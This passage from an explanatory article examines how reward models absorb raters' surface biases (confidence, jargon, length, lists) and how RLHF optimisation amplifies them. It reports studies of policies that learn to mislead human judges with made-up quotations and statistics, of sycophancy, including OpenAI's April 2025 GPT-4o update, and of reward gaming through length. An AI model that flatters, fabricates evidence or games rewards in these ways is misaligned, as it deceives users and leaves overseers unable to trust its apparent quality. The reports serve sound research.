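| Confident and wrong, hesitant and wrong | 77% |
| Confident and right, confident and wrong | 50% |
| Hesitant and right, hesitant and wrong | 50% |

Developers who set β to 1 then look for the rewards that make these choices most likely. The best-fitting reward model scores confident answers 1.2 points higher than hesitant ones and right answers no higher than wrong ones. It would score the dangerous answer about ibuprofen and lithium 1.2 points above the correct one, but it predicts this rater's choices as well as any reward model could.

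A less extreme rater's ratings reflect correctness a little. At w = 0.8, with β still at 4, the best fit gives 0.96 points for confidence and 0.80 for correctness. But a reward model can learn to reward correctness only if it can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so one that can't do this for pharmacology would learn to reward little besides confidence.

### Ratings that can't reveal accuracy

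The usefulness of the fully coarse rater's reward model depends on whether the AI's confident answers are right more often than its hesitant ones, and the ratings don't contain that information. Suppose half of an AI's answers are confident. In one case, its confident answers are right 80% of the time and its hesitant ones 50%, as the rater expects of people. In the other, both kinds are right 65% of the time. Overall accuracy is 65% in both cases, and the rater makes the same choices in both because correctness never affects them.

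| Pairs with one confident and one hesitant answer | Right 80% and 50% | Both right 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Rater chooses the confident answer | 77% | 77% |
| Fitted gap in reward | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Higher-scoring answer is the right one, when only one is right | 80% | 50% |

In the first case the reward model predicts accuracy fairly well, and in the second it does no better than chance. Checking the answers could show which case applies, but adding more raters of the same kind couldn't, because the gap would be 1.2 in both cases.

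*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves a related limit for people who compare stretches of an agent's behaviour by their total reward. In some tasks, two reward functions that call for different behaviour produce the same preferences, even when people make no mistakes, so no fitting method can recover the right one from those preferences.

Random errors are much less of a problem. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates imperfect raters by drawing each choice from the Bradley-Terry formula, so they make most of their mistakes on answers of similar quality. Raising β makes these simulated raters more accurate. It makes the coarse rater more consistent but no more accurate, which makes the problem worse. At β = 10, the coarse rater chooses the confident answer 95% of the time, and the fitted gap grows from 1.2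 to 3.

Reward models can still learn when many of their training ratings are random. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with a quarter of its ratings randomised scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. The score was 0.757 with half the ratings randomised and 0.722 with three quarters. It dropped close to chance, at 0.532, only when all the ratings were random.

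Developers often try to remove careless ratings by checking whether raters agree. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that such checks don't remove an error that raters share, and can even strengthen it. Suppose five coarse raters judge every pair and the developers keep only the pairs on which at least four agree. They would keep about 68% of the mixed pairs but only 38% of the pairs with the same form, where raters can't decide by tone. The confident answer would have won 98% of the remaining mixed pairs, and the fitted gap would rise from 1.2 to about 4.

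### People who really do prefer the category

People could give the same ratings without making a mistake. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a "dichotomy model" in which each person likes one category of message and doesn't care which message they get within it. For example, in political commentary, conservatives want conservative views and liberals want liberal ones.

If 77% of people liked confident prose, 23% liked hesitant prose and nobody cared about anything else, their choices between pairs would match the coarse rater's exactly. The reward model would also be the same, but in this case it would have learned what most people want.

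Xu and colleagues focus mainly on choices among more than two answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer one category and 40% the other. With pairs, the fit correctly puts the majority's category ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. Now suppose people choose among three answers, two of them from the majority's category. The majority's votes split evenly between those two, so each gets 30% and the third answer gets 40%. The fit then puts the minority's category ahead by ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29 points.

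The cause is an assumption called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the Bradley-Terry formula for more than two answers, adding an answer never changes the odds between the existing ones. Xu and colleagues give the example of choosing a favourite pet. Adding "feline" to a choice between "dog" and "cat" should split the cat lovers' votes and leave the dog lovers' votes unchanged, but under the formula "feline" takes votes from both.

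The same reversal occurred in a real reward model trained on answers to whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 stood in for the raters and chose its own fuller answers over GPT-3.5's brief ones about 70% of the time. The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of tests after training on pairs, but in less than half after training on sets of one brief answer and three fuller ones.

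Showing raters more than two answers at a time might help to distinguish taste from coarse thinking. If people were shown two confident answers and a hesitant one, the 23% who like hesitant prose would still choose the hesitant answer. A coarse rater whose errors were independent for each answer would choose it only 13% of the time. But a coarse rater may well choose a category first and then an answer within it, and would then also choose the hesitant answer 23% of the time.

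### Cues that raters slightly dislike

A reward model can also learn to give higher scores for a surface feature that people don't favour at all. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). Ordinary answers can differ in several of these features and in quality at once, so the researchers made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature.

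For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each one to exaggerate the feature. The model then rewrote that version to remove the feature. Both answers in a pair were therefore rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting would affect both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the preferred answer.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the preferences of four reward models trained on the same open collection of preference data conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of cases on average. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% for lists, which people also liked. The correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred, averaged over the five features, was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people.

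In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, when only one answer contained a list, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, even though people disliked jargon when it was the main difference between two answers.

Both results are possible if jargon tends to accompany something raters want. As a made-up example, suppose raters give an extra point to the better-informed answer and take off 0.2 for jargon, and the answer with jargon is better informed in 70% of pairs. In those pairs, the answer with jargon is 0.8 points ahead and wins 69% of the time. In the rest, it is 1.2 points behind and wins 23% of the time. Overall, it wins about 55% of the time.

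A reward model that can detect jargon but not which answer is better informed will fit these choices by adding about 0.2 points for jargon, even though the raters subtracted 0.2. If an experimenter then adds jargon to an answer without making it better informed, the reward model will always score the version with jargon higher, although people will choose it only 45% of the time.

This explanation doesn't require the raters to have mistaken expert-sounding vocabulary for expertise. It fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that complex language didn't lead raters to mark fewer factual errors. A reward model's higher scores for such vocabulary are therefore weak evidence that its raters made that mistake.

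The size of the disagreement is harder to interpret than it looks because the researchers counted only which answer a reward model scored higher, not by how much. A gap of 0.2 points, which under the Bradley-Terry model means a 55% chance of being preferred, counts the same as a gap of 5. As a result, the reward models' preferences may look stronger relative to people's than they are.

A majority of only three votes is also noisy. If each person had a 55% chance of choosing the plainer answer in every pair, the majority of three would choose it about 57% of the time. A reward model that always chose the plainer answer would match what most people want, but would still conflict with the majority of three in about 43% of pairs. Noisy votes could therefore explain much of the 39.4% average conflict. The results for jargon and vagueness are stronger evidence, because noise alone shouldn't push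 the conflict above 50%.

The people who judged the rewritten pairs weren't the raters who produced the training data, and may have had different tastes. Isolating a feature may also make people notice it more, as Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest. A reader might accept "hemodynamic homeostasis" in one answer and object to it only when they see a plainer version of the same sentence beside it.

Some of a reward model's preferences may come from its pretrained base model rather than from raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Meta's Llama differ systematically in the values they reward from those built on Google's Gemma. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on each base and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. It can also be difficult to tell which surface features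 the raters were responding to. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that reward models respond to several correlated features at once, including length, agreement and expressed confidence.

### How few ratings a cue needs

A surface feature can affect a reward model even if very few of the ratings involve it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4. They removed every pair in which either answer contained one of the formatting patterns they were studying, which left 71,600 pairs. Then they added a small number of pairs in which an answer with bold text or a list beat one without that feature, and trained a new reward model on each mixture. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the formatted version in tests on 200 answers for each pattern, counting a tie as half a win.

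| Pairs added | Bold text preferred | Lists preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500) | 88.0% | 77.5% |

About 100 added pairs were enough to make a reward model that had been indifferent to lists clearly prefer them. These pairs were a small percentage of the data, but they were the model's only evidence about formatting, because Zhang and colleagues had removed all the other formatted answers. The added pairs also all favored the formatted answer. In an ordinary dataset, plain answers often beat formatted ones, as they did in Chatbot Arena, so a biased 1% would probably have much less effect.

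The experiment is more informative about rare features. Suppose only a few hundred pairs in a dataset have a medical journal reference in just one of the answers, and raters nearly always favored that answer because of the reference. The remaining hundred thousand pairs would not correct the reward model's learned preference for references, because they contain no cases where a reference failed to help.

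Removing a feature from the training data doesn't guarantee that the reward model will ignore it. Zhang and colleagues' reward model still preferred bold text 57.5% of the time after training on ratings that included no bold text. With 200 tests, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the result is only just distinguishable from chance, but it is consistent with an inherited preference.

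### A reward model before and after human ratings

The pairs that Zhang and colleagues added were artificial. One way to study the effect of real ratings is to compare a reward model before and after training on them. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two open reward models from OpenAssistant in this way. The earlier model had trained on three other preference datasets, and the later one had also trained on the roughly 160,000 human comparisons in HH-RLHF.

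Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo mark every answer for 19 features. Two were the target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, which HH-RLHF is supposed to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and a positive tone, were "spoiler features" that a reward model might pick up by accident. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how many points each feature added to an answer's reward, with the prompt and the other features held constant, and called this number the "feature imprint".

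After training on HH-RLHF, the reward model's imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while its imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an eloquent answer would have beaten an equally good plain one 80% of the time before training and 69% of the time afterwards. Training on these human ratings therefore reduced how much the model rewarded eloquence, which is evidence against the idea that more human ratings always make a reward model favor style more.

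Eloquence still added 0.81 points, though it isn't clear why. The cause could be the earlier datasets' ratings or the base model, or eloquent answers might be better in ways that 19 yes-or-no marks don't record. Revel and colleagues also found that some marks changed when a different language model assigned them.

After training on HH-RLHF, the reward model still scored the answer that raters had rejected higher in 26% of pairs, which Revel and colleagues call alignment resistance. They don't assume that the reward model was always wrong in these cases. GPT-4 Turbo's marks favoured the raters' choice in 86% of the pairs where both the earlier and the later model agreed with the raters, but in only 34% of the pairs where both models disagreed with them. The raters may have been careless in the pairs where both models disagreed with them, and the models right, or language models may share preferences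 that people don't have.

To test how much style alone mattered, Revel and colleagues had another language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new disagreement rose by about 13% when the chosen answer became less positive in tone, and by about 12% when the rejected one became more positive. Changes in eloquence had no clear effect. These effects are small, but the reward model sometimes changed its ranking when little except the tone had changed.

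### Errors that accuracy scores miss

Developers usually test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer that raters chose. This test can't reveal a bias that the raters share, because a reward model with the same bias will do well on it. Wu found that pairwise accuracy is also not very sensitive to random errors.

Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing the recorded choice in a random share of the pairs. The smaller model was built on DeBERTa, a fairly old language model with 86 million parameters, and the larger on a version of Gemma 2 with two billion. Wu measured the strength of the reward signal as the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers in an unaltered test set. Reversing about 16% of the choices halved this gap for the smaller model, and reversing about 33% halved it for the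 larger one.

The smaller model's pairwise accuracy fell by just 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the choices reversed, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%. It dropped to chance only at 50%, where the recorded choices no longer contained any information.

This is roughly what the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Suppose an answer wins 95% of its comparisons with another, which implies a reward gap of 2.9 points. After someone reverses 16% of the choices at random, it wins about 80%, and the gap shrinks to 1.4. The reward model still ranks the same answer first, and accuracy depends only on the ranking. The smaller gap needn't do much harm by itself either, because if every reward is half as large, developers can halve the KL weight, κ, and training will aim for the same policy as before.

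With 30% of the choices reversed, the smaller model ranked about 20% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original data. Accuracy fell by much less because some of the new rankings happened to match the raters' choices. The model would probably have ranked some pairs differently even if Wu had changed only the random seed.

Which choices are wrong also matters. When Wu reversed the choices in the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the signal almost disappeared, and 40% of the test rankings changed. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps changed only 23% of the rankings and left most of the signal intact. If raters rely on tone mainly when they can't separate two answers by content, as Graeber and colleagues' model suggests, their errors will fall mostly on close pairs, where they do the most damage.

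Wu then used the reward models for best-of-N sampling. A language model generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest from the first N, with N doubling from 1 to 64. Wu scored the picks with the reward model trained on unaltered data. Selecting with that same model raised the score by 0.335, and the improvement shrank as Wu reversed more of the choices in the training data. The model trained with half the choices reversed produced no improvement, although its own scores for its picks kept rising as N grew.

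A rise in scores is expected even if the scores are random, because the highest of 64 will usually be higher than the highest of two. Developers therefore can't rely on a reward model's own scores as evidence that answers are improving. The reward model used as the standard was also trained on ordinary raters' judgements. If those raters preferred confident answers, the standard would have scored such answers higher too, and a shift towards confident, wrong answers would have counted as an improvement.

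In Wu's results, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original data to 0.29 with 30% of the choices reversed, then fell to 0.15 with 50% reversed. The paper's headline comparison, an increase from 0.16 with the original data to 0.39 with 50% reversed, is misleading because the second figure is a rank correlation, which is based only on the order of the scores.

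At 50%, the recorded choices contained no information about length or anything else, yet the reward model still tended to rank longer answers first, with a rank correlation of 0.39. This tendency must have come from the base model or the training procedure, not the raters, and it may become more visible when the ratings contain little else to learn. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found something similar in simulated control tasks, where mistaken preferences and distracting features were especially harmful in combination.

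A reward model can also prefer the right reply for a bad reason, which *R-Align* (2026) calls spurious correctness. The paper gives an example from a generative reward model, which writes an explanation of its choice. A user had frozen in front of an audience, and the model correctly preferred a sympathetic reply, but its explanation was that the reply's bullet points were easier to scan than a dense paragraph. This choice counts as correct when measuring accuracy, although the same reasoning would favour an unsympathetic reply with bullet points.

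Tests that control for style are harder. According to *SteerRM* (2026), many reward models score close to chance on the hard, style-controlled part of the RM-Bench benchmark. The reward model fitted to the fully coarse rater would also score 50% if both answers had the same form, however well it had predicted that rater's choices.

Newer reward models may be less easily misled than the ones Wu and Revel and colleagues studied, most of which were built on DeBERTa. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models for a tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. All five showed a statistically significant tendency, but the four recent models did much better than the older one, which was built on DeBERTa.

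## What happens when a model is optimised against that reward

The reward model fitted to the fully coarse rater scores a confident answer 1.2 points above a hesitant one, regardless of whether either is right. Suppose hesitant answers score 0 and confident ones 1.2, and a policy starts by writing both equally often. Its average reward is 0.6, and developers train it to raise that average.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

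Under a KL penalty with weight κ, the policy can't improve any further once moving probability from one answer to another gains nothing, which happens when reward minus penalty is the same for every answer. Rearranging that condition gives the ideal policy:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / κ)

Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, π*(y|x) is the probability after ideal training, and ∝ means that the results must be scaled to add up to 1. With κ = 1, the formula multiplies the odds of a confident answer by exp(1.2), or about 3.3, and the share of confident answers rises from 50% to 77%. With κ = 0.1, nearly every answer is confident and the average reward reaches 1.2. The penalty is then too small to prevent this, because it takes only 0.07 points from an answer that has become twice as likely.

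The formula multiplies the probability of every confident answer to a question by the same factor, whether the answer is right or wrong. Training therefore can't increase the share of those answers that are right, and it can change accuracy only by getting rid of the hesitant ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward in both cases | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Accuracy if confident answers are right 80% of the time and hesitant ones 50% | 65% | 80% |
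| Accuracy if both kinds are right 65% of the time | 65% | 65% |

Developers who watch only the reward would see the same success in both cases. Best-of-N sampling has most of the same effect without any training, since at least one of four samples will be confident 94% of the time.

A rater who pays some attention to correctness can make a large difference. At w = 0.8, the reward model gives 0.96 points for confidence and 0.80 for correctness, so the confident, wrong answer about ibuprofen and lithium beats the hesitant, correct one by 0.16. If the policy could write only those two answers and started by giving each half the time, training with κ = 0.1 would make it give the dangerous one 83% of the time. But a confident, correct answer would score 1.76, so if the policy could write one and the reward model could recognise it as correct, strong training would make the policy give that answer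 almost every time. A biased reward does most harm on questions where the policy can't produce the right answer or the reward model can't identify it.

### How tone can stop being informative

The rise from 65% to 80% depends on confident answers being more accurate than hesitant answers to the same question. Suppose instead that the policy is nearly always confident on easy questions, which it gets right 80% of the time in either tone, and nearly always hesitant on an equal number of hard questions, which it gets right 50% of the time. Overall, confident answers are still right 80% of the time and hesitant ones 50%. Training makes the policy confident on the hard questions too, but it still gets half of them wrong, so its overall accuracy stays at 65%.

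Even when tone is informative within a single question, a policy can reach a reward of 1.2 in two ways. It can give only the answers it would already have given confidently, which makes it right 80% of the time. Or it can keep all its old answers and reword the hesitant ones to sound confident, which leaves it right 65% of the time. With κ = 0.1, the KL penalty is 0.069 points for selecting and 0.075 for rewording. The ideal policy would select, but training only approximates the ideal, and a difference of 0.006 points does little to push it towards selecting.

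Training could plausibly begin by making the confident answers the policy already writes more common, then shift to rewording the hedged ones. By that stage, the remaining questions are mostly ones on which the policy would have hedged, and dropping the hedge is the easiest way to raise the reward, because the phrases that sound certain are much the same in every subject, while the facts have to be learned one by one. By the end, tone no longer indicates whether an answer is correct, even if it was a good guide when the raters made their choices. New ratings from a fully coarse rater wouldn't reveal the change.

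At least one recent experiment found no drift towards overconfidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes training a three-billion-parameter Llama model against a recent open reward model, using a KL weight of only 0.02 and four random seeds. Expressed confidence and accuracy both stayed where they had started, although that changed when the researchers added a length penalty. Meta had already instruction-tuned the starting model, so it may have had less room to become more confident. Still, the result counts against assuming that every policy trained on a learned reward becomes overconfident.

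### When training amplifies agreement

The same mathematics applies to any behaviour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use it to work out when training makes a policy more likely to agree with a user's mistake. They prove that ideal training increases agreement exactly when agreement correlates positively with exp(r/κ) across the starting model's answers to a prompt. When training is weak, agreement increases if answers that agree with the mistake score higher on average than answers that correct it.

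Under strong training, average scores can mislead because a few very high scores count for more than many middling ones. Suppose a policy agrees with a mistake half the time. Every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 5, so agreeing answers average 0.05. Weaker training, with κ = 2, reduces agreement from 50% to about 40%. Stronger training, with κ = 0.5, increases it to 97%, and nearly all the agreeing answers are then the kind that scores 5.

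Shapira and colleagues add that a model confident in its own knowledge, which almost never agrees with the mistake before training, should hardly change. This holds for weak training but not in general. If a model agrees 1% of the time and agreement earns one extra point of reward, ideal training with κ = 0.1 would raise its agreement above 99%. Actual training may not get that far, because a policy is rewarded only for answers it produces, and this one would rarely agree at first.

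They also trace the condition back to the raters. They take all the pairs in which one answer agrees with the mistake and the other corrects it, convert the raters' chance of choosing the agreeing answer into log-odds, and average the results. If the Bradley-Terry model can represent the raters' choices exactly, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers has the same sign as this average. If it can't, the signs still match as long as the raters' bias is large compared with the fitting error.

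Weak training can reduce agreement even when agreeing answers win most comparisons, because its effect depends on the average log-odds that raters choose them. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it is dangerously bad. The agreeing answers win about 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are about −0.09, so weak training would reduce agreement. A few strong rejections of dangerous answers can therefore outweigh a widespread mild preference for being agreed with.

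Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and either added a user's wrong guess or had the user challenge the model's first answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

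As predicted, increasing N in best-of-N sampling made the selected answers agree with the user more often on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less often on the other prompts. A policy trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the supervised version it started from.

This supports the link from reward to behaviour, but the experiments didn't test the link from raters to reward. A reward model's tendency to reward agreement could have come from its pretrained base model. Correction also scored higher than agreement on most prompts, so the overall effect of training depends on which prompts developers use, how often agreement scores higher, and how large the score gaps are.

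### Longer answers in 2023

Researchers had noticed before 2023 that RLHF made answers longer, but mostly treated this as a quirk of the training algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of the improvement in reward came from length. They trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models on three kinds of preference data: human comparisons of answers to general questions, upvotes on the technical site Stack Exchange, and choices that a language model generated.

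The researchers grouped answers by length and compared rewards within each group before and after training, so any improvement within a group couldn't be due to extra length. They also trained other policies with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. The table gives win rates against the model before reinforcement learning, and lengths in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

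| Source of preferences | Length before and after | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Upvotes | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Automatic choices | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The estimate that features other than length accounted for 2% of the gain is rough, because training more than doubled the length of the answers. Few groups of similar-length answers therefore included answers from both before and after training. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL weight, the lengths overlapped more. Length still explained most of the gain, but other features accounted for about 15%.

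It is less clear whether the longer answers were worse. The win rates come from language models used in place of human judges, and these may favour length themselves, but length doesn't fully explain their choices. In the setting with human comparisons, picking the longest of eight answers sampled before optimisation gave an average of 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while a policy rewarded only for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty stopped that policy from padding its answers with repetition and pushed it towards more descriptive ones.

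The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Its reward model for human comparisons agreed with people only 61.5% of the time, so it had learned little besides length for a policy to optimise. The study also didn't measure whether the longer answers were more or less accurate.

### Wrong answers that pass more often

Developers can count words, but it is harder for them to notice that wrong answers have become more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) tested for this by asking people to judge answers a model gave before and after training, on tasks where the researchers knew the correct answers.

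In the question-answering task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for it. The 35 raters, most of whom said they were teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but reading it properly would probably take about 15 minutes. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

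Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One imitated people's judgements of arguments on this task, and the other had learned from votes in Chatbot Arena. For programming they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. This reward imitated what raters did in a pilot study, and it correlated better with the raters' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

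The table shows how often raters reached the wrong verdict and what share of wrong answers they accepted. Wen and colleagues calculated that share using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
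| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

True accuracy barely rose in any of the three. Raters judging the model trained with the task-specific reward did worse than chance.

Lack of effort doesn't explain this well. Raters used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the model's programs after training (558 seconds, up from 540). They also earned more for being accurate, with $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for a wrong one.

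The trained question-answering model made up more convincing quotations and statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. One rater accepted a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" seemed to support it. This resembles a judgement by surface category, because a quotation or figure looks like evidence whether or not it is real. In programming, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the rater wrote. This result is different because a rater who relies on a few tests is judging by real but incomplete evidence, not by how professional the program looks.

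### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the training was too unusual to show what ordinary RLHF does. They found in the code that the policy received only about the first 482 tokens of each passage. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the questions. The reward models received none of the passage. When Chandna and colleagues trained a policy with the original code, it gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

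They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. With a general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They conclude that the original model learned to persuade because it had no way to learn to answer correctly.

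Wen and colleagues said they had deliberately limited the reward model's information, since real raters can't check long documents either. That reasonably describes some raters, including those with three minutes per question. Hiding most of the passage from the policy is harder to defend, because that restriction doesn't correspond to a rater's shortage of time. The 2024 paper also presented its training as standard practice without mentioning either restriction.

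The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF misleads people by this much, but it doesn't overturn the human results. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and they reran only the version with a general reward model. Raters did accept more wrong answers from the trained model, whatever caused the change. The corrected model's wrong answers, still 28% of the total, may also have been more convincing than before.

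The programming task had milder problems. Around a third of the problem descriptions were too long for the policy's input and lost their endings. Programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read.

Together, the two results fit the worked example. A reward model that never sees the passage is like a rater with a w of 1, because it can judge an argument only by how it reads. Once the reward model could compare the argument with the passage, and the policy could find the right answer there, the policy could most easily earn more reward by answering correctly. Wen and colleagues found something similar when they trained their models on true correctness: accuracy improved, and the remaining errors misled raters far less often.

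### Two releases in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI traced the problem to its rewards. In passages quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company explains that the update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

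A small shift in the balance between rewards can reverse the effect of training. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the main reward subtracts 0.5 points for flattery and the thumbs reward adds 0.8. If the thumbs reward has 20% of the weight, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.24 points, so training makes it less common. At 50%, flattery raises the total by 0.15 points, so training makes it more common.

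According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the sycophancy, and testers had instructions to look at tone and style but not to look for it. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users in a trial had responded well. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, though, their approval in a trial is weak evidence that a model isn't flattering them.

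OpenAI is in a position to know what it changed, when it released the update and how the model behaved. Its explanation of the cause is an inference that outsiders can't test without access to the reward signals. The claim that users mistook agreement for accuracy is a further inference, because people can click thumbs-up just because a reply made them feel better.

The GPT-4o update also concerns users' judgements rather than paid raters'. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training makes a model more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, as ChatGPT's users do. The update is consistent with this conjecture but provides no comparison with independent raters. If the main reward signal drew on paid raters' judgements, those judgements were helping to limit sycophancy.

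Meta released Llama 4 in the same month and advertised a high score on LMArena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, for an experimental version of the Llama 4 Maverick model. Meta noted that it had optimised this version for conversation. The model that people could download was a different one. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the version on its site had been customised to appeal to voters.

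Those statements establish that Meta entered a specially tuned model and that its score shouldn't have been read as the public model's. They don't show how Meta tuned it or whether voters thought its answers were more accurate. The model may have gained votes through its style, which would fit the evidence on length and formatting, but a conversational model can also be more pleasant to use without misleading anyone.

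### How persuasive current models are

The models that Wen and colleagues trained were small even by 2024 standards. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on what stronger models can do. In three of its four experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, then rated their agreement again. The AI models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

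AI shifted opinions by about 13 points compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points, although they had picked the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and stood to win up to £1,000. Professional canvassers shifted them by 6.9 points. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

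Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The restriction also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

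Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved, and the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims were associated with feeling well informed as closely as accurate claims were.

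This resembles the mistake of treating thoroughness as a sign of accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that people may use the number of arguments as a cue to the strength of a case. But a long list of claims is also more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing, or each claim may persuade a little. Their data can't separate these explanations.

Confident wording explained less of the AI's persuasive advantage than the category account might suggest. The AI used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders but also hedged less, and adjusting for these differences didn't reduce its advantage. A rater who has learned to distrust a confident tone could still be persuaded by a long answer full of plausible facts.

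The study doesn't show that preference training made the models persuasive, because Hackenburg and colleagues instructed them to persuade and didn't compare versions from before and after RLHF. Its participants also had a conversation of about 14 minutes, whereas a rater usually reads two competing answers, one of which may expose the other's mistakes. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a rater's choice enters the preference data within minutes, before the effect can fade.

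## Designing the rating task

Developers can change the rating task to address a rater's bias before it reaches a reward model. A better task might lower the category weight w, make the content easier to judge, hide differences in form, or change the familiar situation the rater has in mind. Some research exists on each approach, but few experiments measured whether raters chose fewer confident, wrong answers.

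### Time, knowledge and permission to pass

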